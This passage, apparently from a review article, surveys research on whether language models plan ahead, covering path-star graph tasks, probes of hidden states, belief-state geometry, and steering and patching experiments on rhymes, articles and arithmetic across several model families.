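An ordinary transformer with 32 layers solved 80% of the small Sudokus, barely more than the two-layer one, so extra depth doesn't explain the improvement. The two-layer lookahead model solved 89% with 15 repeated passes, which use roughly as much computation as 30 layers. With the repeated passes but only the last hidden state trained to predict a token, the model still did better than with next-token training, but by a smaller margin. Both the extra computation and the training on later tokens therefore seem to contribute.

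The method has not yet worked as well on language models. Noci and colleagues used it to fine-tune two small pretrained models, Olmo 2 (1 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion), and tested them on mathematics and logic. The results were mixed and overall no better than with ordinary fine-tuning. The pretrained models seemed to struggle to learn lookahead at all. Lookahead may be easier to build in from the start than to add later, but nobody knows whether it would help a large model trained on ordinary text.

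### From graphs to ordinary text

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same failure affects stories. Suppose a friend betrays the hero in chapter two and turns out in chapter four to have been a double agent. The writer had to know the secret before writing the betrayal. A model trained by teacher forcing reads the betrayal first, so it can learn to make sense of the revelation without learning to prepare for it. They predict that such a model would write arbitrary twists and then contrive explanations for them, but they didn't test this conjecture.

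Ordinary text differs from the path-star task in ways that should make lookahead easier to learn. In the path-star task, a model can identify the first node only by tracing the complete chain, but a novel contains hints about later events. If the friend avoids a question in chapter one, a model that uses this hint can predict the betrayal slightly better, and gradient descent can build on that small gain. Text also contains dependencies of every length. Some secrets come out in the next sentence, so the data already include the shorter problems that Frydenlund had to add.

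The later words also remain harder to predict than the later nodes of a graph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model needs to anticipate "accountant". Teacher forcing then supplies "an", but "an" doesn't determine the next word the way node *a* determines node *b*. The model still has to work out the profession from "financial records", so its loss on "accountant" trains much of the computation it needs one token earlier to choose "an".

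Some text does resemble the star graph. A mathematical proof may start by making an error smaller than $\varepsilon/3$, because three such errors will later add up to $\varepsilon$. Its author found the 3 by working backwards, but that work does not appear in the proof, and the later lines are routine once the 3 is given. The many shorter textbook proofs that use $\varepsilon/2$ could help a model learn this kind of choice, and the theorem itself may indicate how many terms to expect. But the improvements on graphs faded as the graphs grew, so some long dependencies may remain out of reach of next-token training, even with plenty of easier examples.

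So the path-star task shows that a model won't always learn to look ahead when doing so would lower its loss. It doesn't establish that teacher forcing prevents lookahead in general, and Frydenlund warns against treating graph search as a stand-in for search in natural data.

### Whether training on its own output would help

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing weakens the pressure to plan because the model never has to continue from its own bad choice. In reinforcement learning, a model that wrote "a" too early would have to continue from it, and either write "a accountant" or use another word. A grader could then mark down the whole answer. They offer this as a hypothesis, and their main experiments compare instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models of different sizes, not different training methods.

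The extra pressure from reinforcement learning might not be enough on the path-star task. A model that already follows edges perfectly succeeds or fails on its first node, so the reward depends only on whether it picked the right arm. Teacher forcing already provides that information, and with five arms it provides more, because the training text contains the correct node while a failed attempt rules out only one arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan raise the related concern that, on harder tasks, a model that can't plan at all may almost never produce a good plan by chance, leaving reinforcement learning with nothing to reward. Reinforcement learning seems better suited to strengthening a weak ability to plan than to creating one.

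Reinforcement learning may also reward planning that the model writes out. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), a study of hidden planning on graphs, uses next-token training because reinforcement learning usually lets a model write out intermediate steps. A model could then solve the small graph without any hidden lookahead by writing G, b, a and copying the list in reverse. Frydenlund found that models learn this method easily when the training text includes the reversed list.

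## Reading later text from hidden states

The failures on the path-star task were visible in the models' output, but output alone can't confirm that a model looks ahead. Researchers therefore search the hidden states for information about later text, usually with a probe.

### How a probe works

A probe is a small model trained to read a given property from hidden states. Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model represents the animal in a story before it writes the first word. They give it thousands of prompts asking for animal stories, record the hidden state $h$ at the end of each prompt, let the model write, and note which animal appears. A simple probe gives each animal $a$ a score

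$$s_a = w_a \cdot h + c_a$$

and training adjusts the numbers $w_a$ and $c_a$ until the right animal usually scores highest. The language model itself doesn't change. The researchers then test the probe on prompts that it hasn't seen.

The result means little without a baseline. If 60% of the stories are about foxes, a probe that always predicts "fox" is right 60% of the time. Researchers can also shuffle the labels, so that each hidden state is paired with the animal from another story, and check that the probe now fails. The most demanding baseline is a predictor given the same text but no hidden states, because the text alone can make the animal easy to guess. For example, a prompt that mentions a henhouse suggests that a fox will appear.

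This baseline matters because the model computes its hidden states from the text so far. Anything a probe reads in them must follow from the text and the model's parameters, so the probe measures how easy the information is to extract. A powerful probe may also do much of the predicting itself. Even if a hidden state only records the words "The kettle began to", the probe could learn from its own training that "whistle" often comes next.

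Hanna and Ameisen give an example in which a probe could predict later text from a hidden state even though the model hasn't planned that text. A model that has written 0, 2, 4, 6 will next write 8, 10 and 12. A probe could predict the 12 from the hidden state at the 6, because that state only has to represent the 6 for the probe to work out the rest. The model just adds 2 each time, so it doesn't have to compute the 12 until it has written the 10.

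Even information that the model did compute may have no effect on what it writes. A passenger can read the time from a car's dashboard, but the engine doesn't use it.

### Why later text should be readable

There is a theoretical reason to expect a model's hidden states to contain information about later text, even if the model was trained only to predict the next token. Suppose a text comes from a source that moves between several internal states as it produces tokens. A reader sees only the tokens, so the best it can do is track the probability of each state. These probabilities are the reader's belief state.

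*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. A reader who starts at an unknown point and sees 01 knows exactly where the source is in its cycle, because no other part of the cycle can produce 01. The random digit comes next, followed by a 0. A reader who sees 10 is left with two equally likely possibilities. Either the 0 was the random digit, in which case 0 and 1 come next, or the 1 was, in which case a 1 and a random digit come next.

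| Digits seen | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the digit after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 25% |

A predictor that kept only its next-digit probabilities would treat the histories 01 and 10 alike, and would predict worse one step later. If the next digit is 0 in both cases, the digit after it is certain to be 0 if the history was 01 and 1 if it was 10. Good next-token prediction therefore requires keeping track of a distinction that doesn't affect the current prediction.

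To update a belief $\eta$ after seeing a token $x$, the ideal reader computes

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that a source in one state produces $x$ and moves to another. The denominator, in which $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

A recurrent network has to carry the whole belief forward to predict as well as possible, but a transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it could work out what it needs at each position. Shai and colleagues accept that the theory's implications are much less obvious for transformers, which is why their experiments matter.

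The researchers trained small transformers from scratch, only to predict the next token, on sources with three to five states. For a three-state source called Mess3, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal pattern. A linear probe reproduced this pattern from the last layer's hidden states. The pattern emerged gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs, the probe mapped every hidden state to the centre of the triangle.

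In Mess3, however, the next-token probabilities are enough to determine the belief, so this result can't show that the model represents anything beyond those probabilities. Another source produces two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the model's representations of these beliefs. They closely matched the distances between the true beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched the distances between next-token probabilities ($R^2 = 0.31$). So the model kept distinctions that mattered only for later tokens. The complete pattern appeared only when the probe read all the layers together.

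Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the models use these representations. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the two-bit task perfectly without storing beliefs in a form that a linear probe can read. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that the artificial source determines everything in its toy language, so a model might track beliefs there but not in real text.

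Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, partly answer this with six existing language models. Judging by their names, the two Llama models are base models and the two Qwen models have had post-training. The researchers gave the models 20,000-letter sequences (beginning, for example, "F Q V F Q") from 40 artificial sources. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes recovered the beliefs from the last 5,000 positions with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and source, while shuffled beliefs gave extremely low scores.

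For two of the four families of sources, the probes did better than is possible by working back from the true next-letter probabilities. But some of the high scores probably come from general structure in the hidden states. For three families, the probes could read beliefs surprisingly well even when each letter depended on at most the one before it.

Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief at the last ten positions with a different one. The model's predictions moved towards those the new belief implied, most clearly when they made the change in the last third of the layers. When they steered beliefs in early layers, later layers in the Llama and Qwen models seemed to erase the change and restore the original prediction. This looks like the self-repair that follows ablation, but the letters were still in the context, so the later layers may have recomputed the original belief from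 them. Whether the additional belief information affects anything beyond the next letter remains unresolved.

### From the next few tokens to whole answers

An ideal predictor of ordinary text would likewise track the subject, the style and the writer's likely intentions, because all of these affect later words. The first experiments had a narrower aim, which was to read later words directly from hidden states. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J-6B, a base model that continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They copied the hidden state at "in" into an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model still produced the same words. With a prompt optimised for the task, they recovered tokens after the next one with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a predictor based on common pairs of tokens.

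The 48% is too high a measure of how much one hidden state contains, because the altered run received "New" as input before it had to produce "York", and GPT-J's remaining layers could process the copied state further. Linear probes had neither advantage and were less accurate. Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly. Their method worked best where the text was already predictable. It correctly predicted the token after the next one 26% of the time when the model gave its next token a probability below 30%, and 95% of the time when that probability was above 90%.

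Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked much further ahead. They trained probes on the hidden states of prompts to predict six properties of the complete answer:

- its length
- the number of reasoning steps in a mathematical solution
- which of four animals a story would feature
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
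- whether its verdict on a factual statement would match the truth

They tested four base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned versions. The probes could read all six properties to some degree in both the base and the tuned models. The table shows how well the probes ranked answers from Qwen2-7B by length and number of steps, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship.

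| Property and test | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Length, same dataset | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Length, different dataset | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Reasoning steps, same dataset | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Reasoning steps, different dataset | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Instruction tuning made response length much easier to read from hidden states but didn't change how well the number of reasoning steps could be read, so next-token training must have been enough to make the number of steps readable. However, neither property necessarily involves a plan. A person who has never seen the model could guess from the prompt that a request for an essay will get a longer answer than a request for a synonym, and that a harder sum will take more steps. For properties with a fixed set of options, Dong and colleagues compared their probes with random guessing, which doesn't rule out that those properties could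 also be guessed from the prompt.

Dong and colleagues guarded against one shortcut. If a model answers in French or English depending on the prompt, a probe could tell "oui" from "yes" just by detecting the language. They therefore asked for an explanation before the final choice, so that the first token wouldn't reveal the choice. But the question itself may still reveal it, since a model that strongly favours one option from the start will probably choose it after any explanation.

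The animal in the story is a better candidate for a plan, because several animals would fit the prompt. The probes could read it well at the start, less well in the middle of the text before its first mention, and then better again. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model forms an outline, focuses on local wording and then returns to the outline. But they trained the probes on hidden states from the prompt, so the fall could also mean that the model had changed the information into a form those probes couldn't read.

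Hanna and Ameisen object to calling any of this planning. In their view, a model plans only if its representation of a later word causes it to write that word and also shapes the words leading up to it. A successful probe establishes neither, and they point out that probes can read information a model doesn't use. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested for causes, and define planning only as encoding long-term properties that don't follow from the next token.

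### Paths that the model doesn't take

Planning often involves comparing alternatives, and a probe trained on the text a model actually wrote can't detect the ones it rejected. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for them without a conventional probe, partly because a probe can add its own knowledge to what it reads. They trained a network to compress groups of hidden states into a limited set of codes, then counted how often particular codes occurred together. The mutual information between two codes $A$ and $B$ is

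$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

It is zero if knowing one code doesn't help to predict the other.

The researchers trained small transformers from scratch, some to predict the next token and others to predict several tokens at once. They gave each model a graph with two correct paths from a start to a goal, plus a decoy path that shared no nodes with them. They then compared how much each model's computation on the prompt revealed about the correct path the model didn't take and about the decoy.

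| Training and path length | Information about unused path ÷ information about decoy | Paths solved |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token, 4 nodes | 7.60 | 92% |
| Multi-token, 4 nodes | 6.29 | 88% |
| Next-token, 6 nodes | 1.45 | 60% |
| Multi-token, 6 nodes | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios are above 1, so the models, including those trained only to predict the next token, retained more about the unused correct path than about the decoy. They may not have compared the two correct paths, though, because a model that traced every edge back from the goal would record both and not the decoy.

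Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured the horizon in a similar way, by estimating how much information the computation on the prompt shared with the last layer's hidden state before each later token. On text from an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token. On four-node paths, the prompt computation shared more information with the state for the second unknown node than with the state for the first, as though the model had started from the goal.

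Some of this shared information would exist without any lookahead, because the later states can attend to the prompt too. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use mutual information only for comparisons within an experiment, not as a direct measure of planning. The contrast between the grammar and the paths is therefore more informative than either horizon alone.

### How far ahead written reasoning looks

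In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. If it had already worked out the answer internally, a probe should be able to read that answer well before the last step. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* on 12 tasks, using Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained further by reinforcement learning, neither of which is a base model.

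The clearest result comes from a task in which the models went through a list in writing to decide whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times. With one digit left to check, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, which is about chance. After the last digit was checked, this rose to 0.97 in the smaller model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B. That digit had been in the prompt from the start, so a model that looked even one step ahead could have represented the answer sooner.

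Answers to questions of common sense and general knowledge were often partly readable from the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues call this a vague hint because it was less accurate than asking the model to answer immediately without reasoning. That comparison puts the probe at a slight disadvantage, since it has only one layer's hidden state and a small network, while a model that answers immediately can use all its layers. The hint was still useful. When the researchers skipped the written reasoning wherever the early signal was confident, Qwen3-32B answered 16.2% of the common-sense questions directly, and its average accuracy over all the tasks barely changed.

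Individual tokens were readable only a short way ahead. In the smaller model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, after which accuracy declined. It declined less on tasks where the reasoning follows a fixed written pattern, such as checking one digit after another. This resembles Hanna and Ameisen's counting example, because a regular format makes later tokens readable even if the model has no plan.

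The probes' success at predicting the length of the reasoning was similarly misleading. They predicted it well for the digit task, where it grows with the length of the list in the prompt. They did poorly when a model had to follow a path between two points in a graph, because the prompt doesn't show the length of the path. The lengths that Dong and colleagues read from hidden states may partly reflect similar cues in the prompt.

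### Events in a story

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the event as its unit of lookahead, because a story can have a direction long before its wording is settled. Four instruction-tuned models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, each wrote 500 long stories. Another language model then identified 23,355 important events and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the story's world, or a combination of these. Human judges accepted 92% of the events they checked.

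Probes at the end of each event predicted the labels of later events. In all four models, they beat a baseline that used only the frequency of each label, for at least the next four events. Jung and colleagues then gave text-only predictors the same part of the story, as numerical summaries from a separate embedding model. The table gives average precision for the next event, where a perfect score is 1.

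| Model | Label frequencies only | Better text-only predictor | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.472 | 0.611 | 0.701 |
| Qwen | 0.430 | 0.602 | 0.643 |
| Gemma | 0.472 | 0.673 | 0.754 |
| Mistral | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.656 |

The text alone accounted for 57–81% of the probe's advantage over label frequencies. The rest is evidence that hidden states make the next event easier to predict than these summaries of the text do, though a better text-only predictor might remove this remaining advantage. From the second event onwards, the probes no longer reliably beat both text-only predictors. A reader can also predict some later events from the text, for example that two characters who have quarrelled will probably have another scene together.

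### Why the horizons differ

The measured horizon depends heavily on the baseline. In the story experiment, the same probes on the same stories have a horizon of at least four events when compared with label frequencies, but one event when compared with a text baseline. Dong and colleagues report a horizon of a whole answer, which might also shrink if they compared their probes with a good reader of the prompt.

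Broad properties of a text can also be predicted further ahead than its exact words, just as a cold January is easier to predict than the temperature on the 14th. Neighbouring events in Jung and colleagues' stories were on average 344 characters apart, or several dozen tokens. Predicting one event ahead can therefore reach further into the text than the roughly ten tokens over which information faded in the artificial grammar, although the probe predicts only the kind of event.

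The grammar and graph results show that the task matters even when the model and the measure stay the same. A model can continue a grammatical sentence by attending mainly to what comes next, but the first node of a path depends on the goal. The answer to the digit task also depends on every item, but the models could write down a running count, so they had little need to work out the result in advance. The short horizon that Xu and colleagues found may therefore reflect the use of written reasoning more than the limit of what a model can prepare internally.

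## Changing hidden plans to see whether the text changes

A probe can use a model's hidden states on a story prompt to predict which animal the model will write about, but the model itself may not use that information. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen paired each prompt with one that had led to a different animal, then copied the second prompt's last-token hidden states into the first prompt at every layer. The new story featured the second prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal stayed the same. This held for instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3 8B and of Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

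The last token therefore can't have been the main source of the model's choice of animal. The rest of the prompt was unchanged, and the model could attend to it again when writing the animal's name. The stories also needed little preparation for a particular animal. One describes a "small, curious fox", and those adjectives suit many other animals.

### Steering, patching and feature circuits

Steering adds a chosen direction to a hidden state. For rhymes, researchers can average the hidden state at the end of many lines that rhyme with "pain", do the same for "sick", and subtract:

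$$v = \bar h_{\text{pain}} - \bar h_{\text{sick}}$$

They then add $v$, usually scaled up a little, while the model reads a new line that ends in "brick". If the following line ends in "rain" instead of "trick", something in $v$ affects the rhyme. Averaging removes most of what is specific to individual lines but keeps every consistent difference between the two groups, so if the lines that rhyme with "pain" are gloomier, adding $v$ will also make the text gloomier.

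Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run, as in the animal experiment. It needs only a pair of prompts, but it replaces all the information in that state. Researchers therefore also patch in zeros, or a state from an unrelated sentence, to check that just damaging the original state doesn't have the same effect.

Feature circuits show more of the steps in between. Researchers first train a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates one of the model's feed-forward layers. It turns the layer's input $h$ into a long list $z$, from which it reconstructs the layer's output:

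$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{output} \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The list has 163,840 entries per layer in the transcoders for Qwen-3. Training keeps nearly all of these entries, called features, at zero on any given input. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active and the tokens it makes more likely, so one feature might stand for accounting and another for words that end in "-it".

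To trace how features affect each other on one prompt, the researchers hold the model's attention patterns fixed. Each feature's direct effect on a later one is then its activation times a constant. For example, if the activation is 3 and the constant is 0.5, the feature adds 1.5 to the later one. The strongest links form the circuit.

A circuit is only a hypothesis about the model, because the transcoder imitates the model imperfectly. The method also holds attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't show why the model attended where it did. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They test a circuit by weakening or strengthening its features in the original model.

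### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The first is forward planning, in which the model represents a word beyond the next token and that representation causes the model to write the word. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation shapes the words leading up to the planned word.

In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas". If erasing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", it has planned forward, though it may only be keeping a fact ready for later. Backward planning requires the later word to influence an earlier one, which doesn't happen here because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called.

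### Rabbit, habit and green

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a post-trained model, to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could produce this line without a plan, by writing plausible words until near the end of the line, then choosing one that rhymes and fits. The researchers expected this and set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

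The circuit suggested that the model had candidate rhymes in mind before it began the new line. At "it", the model had active features for the sound of the rhyme, and at the line break it had active features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features contributed to the choice of "rabbit" at the end of the line. They also fed into features for comparisons, which helped produce "like" near the beginning.

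Lindsey and colleagues then changed these features at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line about a powerful habit. When they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green", it ended the line in "green". The same intervention at other positions did not change the last word. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

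In the carrot couplet, the planned word affected both the ending and the words before it, so the model met both conditions. The 70% success rate is weaker evidence because it counts only endings. One published success describes a bot "who tried to be helpful and green", where the earlier words do little to set up "green". Lindsey and colleagues also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have missed the features, or the model may not have planned.

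In a small disturbance test, the experimenters removed the model's target word, "rabbit", at the start of the line and let it continue. The model wrote "habit" instead, and the line still rhymed and made sense. This may have been an easy recovery, because the sound of "grab it" was still available from the first line and "habit" was already active at the line break. "Habit" only had to become the strongest candidate, rather as a backup head takes over after ablation.

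In the "green" experiment, the model wrote towards "green" and lost the rhyme, although the first line was still in its context. The couplet therefore kept its rhyme when the target was removed but not when it was replaced, because a model that follows whatever target it finds at the line break will also follow a wrong one.

### "An" before "accountant"

The choice between "a" and "an" is a simpler case of backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen tested it in five instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, including the one for "accountant".

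Every model wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest models always wrote "a", even when "an" was correct. Accuracy on "an" rose with model size, and only the 14-billion-parameter model passed 80%.

On a similar task, the smaller models tended to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, but they didn't use the answer one token earlier to choose "is" instead of "are".

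The circuits contained features for the coming noun, such as accounting, at the position where the model predicts the article. When Hanna and Ameisen removed these features from examples that a model had got right, "an" became less likely. Multiplying the features by five in examples the model had got wrong made "an" much more likely, while boosting random features didn't help. Neither intervention had much effect on "a". That makes sense if "a" is the default and a model only needs information about the noun to predict "an".

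The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models also responded to these interventions. Far fewer of the noun features were active when the models failed on "an" than when they succeeded, so they seem to have had the mechanism but used it unreliably.

Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation, that a feature for "accountant" raises the probability of "an" directly because the two words so often occur together. When they changed the noun features and held all the others fixed, the effect was much weaker, so most of it must pass through other features, including some that stand for writing "a" or "an". The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but they argue that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog", where they found the same kind of mechanism. In a test with ten Chinese sentences, swapping the noun features also changed the measure word before the noun, in up to 52% of cases.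 Results were much poorer for the Spanish articles "el" and "la", and the models had few noun features there.

All this concerns a single word of lookahead, the shortest distance that could count.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested the base versions of the five models, but examined only their outputs. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the base models chose "an" correctly slightly more often than the tuned ones. The tuned models were much better at choosing between "is" and "are", and only they became reliable on "is". The base models could do the arithmetic, since they gave the right number even after the wrong verb. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to the training data, because the descriptions resemble ordinary text while mathematics is a focus of instruction tuning. Next-token training is evidently enough to teach the choice of "an", but without interventions on the base models,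 these results can't show that a representation of "accountant" causes that choice.

### Couplets in Qwen-3

The same tuned models showed much less planning in poetry. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines, and the largest model completed about 60% of the couplets with a proper rhyme. Its circuits mostly suggested the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected from Claude. The model started the second line with little sign of a target. Near the end, features that mark an approaching line ending made it attend back to the end of the first line, where it picked up the sound to rhyme with.

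Hanna and Ameisen then weakened the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those from a different couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, a decent rate given how often they rhyme at all. The researchers count this as forward planning.

Backward planning also requires the words before the rhyme to suit it. Hanna and Ameisen took the line written under steering and the original line, cut the last word from each, and let the model finish both with the steering still on. If the model had shaped the steered line for its new ending, it should have been more likely to write the new rhyme there, but it was equally likely to do so in either line. The steering had changed the earlier words, and in the larger models it changed them sooner than random sampling did, but the changes didn't make the new rhyme any more natural.

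In a few couplets, however, the 14-billion-parameter model's circuits had a feature for a specific word, such as "night", that was active before the phrase "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen used such features to steer the models on fragments of children's stories. The feature for "dream" sometimes led to "had a recurring dream", which is planning over a short phrase because the earlier words prepare for the last. But only about 10% of the largest model's outputs contained the target word, adapted to it and made sense.

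### Evidence from base models

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) came to a much more positive conclusion. They tested 23 models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and described implicit planning as universal among them. Nearly half were base models. The researchers intervened on these too, which makes their study the best evidence on whether next-token training alone produces planning.

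They steered models between pairs of rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-ing", by changing the hidden state at a single position. This worked in every model when the position was the last word of the first line. Most models then wrote the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. Only the weakest rhymers, all small base models, wrote it much less often than that.

Their test of backward planning uses the second line by itself. One model followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers removed the first line, deleted "trick" and let the model fill the gap. The model had only the rest of the second line to guide it to "trick", "stick" or another word with that sound. Every model, including every base model, produced the right sound more often than chance. When the second line had been written under steering, the models produced the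 new rhyme sound at similar rates.

A poem's subject might explain part of this. First lines that end in "night" or "light" are probably more likely than others to be about darkness and stars. If the second line stays on the subject, "night" is a good guess for its last word even if the model never planned it. Comparing with chance doesn't remove this effect, and steering may not either, since the average difference between two groups of lines can include a difference in subject.

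A second experiment avoids the problem. Maar and colleagues wrote questions for pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale". Steering a question about elephants towards "whale" made the models write "a" more often and "an" less often, before they had written any noun. The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the first sound of the next word, not on the subject, so the models must have used information about the coming word. All 23 models shifted towards the article that fits the new noun. Steering often failed to change the noun itself, probably because the models also held information about the answer at other positions.

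In a harder test, Gemma3 27B had to say how many keys are left if 4 out of 7 are lost. The answer starts "Now there", and the model normally continues with "are 3". Steering it towards an answer of 1 made it write "is" in 93% of runs and "1" in 58%. When the researchers instead added "is" to the prompt, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have changed the planned number as well as the verb. This was one of the most responsive prompts, though, and across the whole test set steering changed the number in fewer than 10% of cases. The researchers don't specify whether they used the base or the tuned version of the model.

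The article experiment clearly shows backward planning in base models, which refutes the claim that next-token training can't produce lookahead. Like Hanna and Ameisen's task, it tests planning about one word ahead. For longer distances, the evidence from base models comes from the rhyming tasks, where the models probably do prepare for the rhyme, but this is harder to separate from the effect of subject matter. Instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on both kinds of task, so post-training may strengthen planning that base models already do.

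### What the line break holds

Claude represented its candidate rhyme words at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for something similar in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In all three families, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. In the largest model of each family, the probes were much more accurate there than at the first word of the new line.

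Ma and Rui then used patching to test whether the models relied on it. In one pair of prompts, the first line was "She felt a sudden sense of fright" or the same line ending in "fear". They ran the "fright" version and patched in hidden states from the "fear" version, either at the last word or at the line break. A successful patch produced a second line that rhymed with "fear", such as "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the model switched to the other rhyme when they patched all the layers at one position, over 100 attempts from five pairs of prompts.

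| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the rhyme information at the line break. In the other models, a probe could read the rhyme there, but changing it did not affect the text.

Ma and Rui also patched Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time. In the early layers, the rhyme depended on the last word. Around layer 30, the effect of patching at that word dropped and the effect at the line break rose, reaching 63% at layer 33. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carried most of the information from the last word to the line break. The percentages are rough because there were only five pairs of prompts, and at layer 33 they ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs. Steering with far more data gave the same pattern.

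Ma and Rui identify their models only by family and size. Qwen3-32B must have had post-training, since its developer released no base version. Which version of Gemma-3-27B they used matters less, because Maar and colleagues could steer both the base and tuned versions at the line break.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict between the claims that planning is "universal" and that it occurs in a single model disappears when the studies are compared at the same position. At the line break, Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui, who didn't test Gemma 2, found the effect there only in Gemma 3 27B. At the last word of the first line, both groups could change the rhyme in most models.

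The last word of the first line is part of the input, so replacing its hidden state for "fright" with the one for "fear" is close to editing the prompt. Any model that can rhyme should respond to this change, even one that doesn't compute the rhyme until the end of the second line. An effect at this position therefore shows that the model uses the first line, but it is little evidence that the model plans ahead.

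An effect at the line break is more interesting because a line break has no sound, so the model must have put the rhyme there. But it may only have copied the sound of the last word. In Claude, the line break held "rabbit", a word that had not yet appeared. The open models seem to hold something less specific. When Maar and colleagues steered between "light" and "night", which rhyme, the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B.

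The disagreement about backward planning is more substantial, and comes mainly from differences between the tests. Maar and colleagues remove the first line, so even a slight lean toward a rhyme in the remaining words can produce an above-chance result. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and leave the steering on. Together these push the model strongly toward the new rhyme whatever words precede it, so a slight lean could easily go unnoticed. Both results would follow if models make the words before a rhyme a little more suitable, but not enough to matter when they can look up the rhyme anyway. Ma and Rui didn't test this, since they measured only the final rhyme.

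Hanna and Ameisen also studied models that rhyme poorly. In Maar and colleagues' tests, instruction-tuned Gemma3 1B rhymed slightly better than instruction-tuned Qwen3 8B. A model that often fails to rhyme has less opportunity to prepare for a rhyme. Both groups find more planning in larger models, so the weak results in Qwen-3 are a poor guide to today's largest systems.

### Moves in chess

A chess-playing network offers a cleaner example of backward planning over several steps. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. The network is a transformer that processes the squares of the board much as a language model processes tokens. The researchers examined its choices without the search that the program normally runs.

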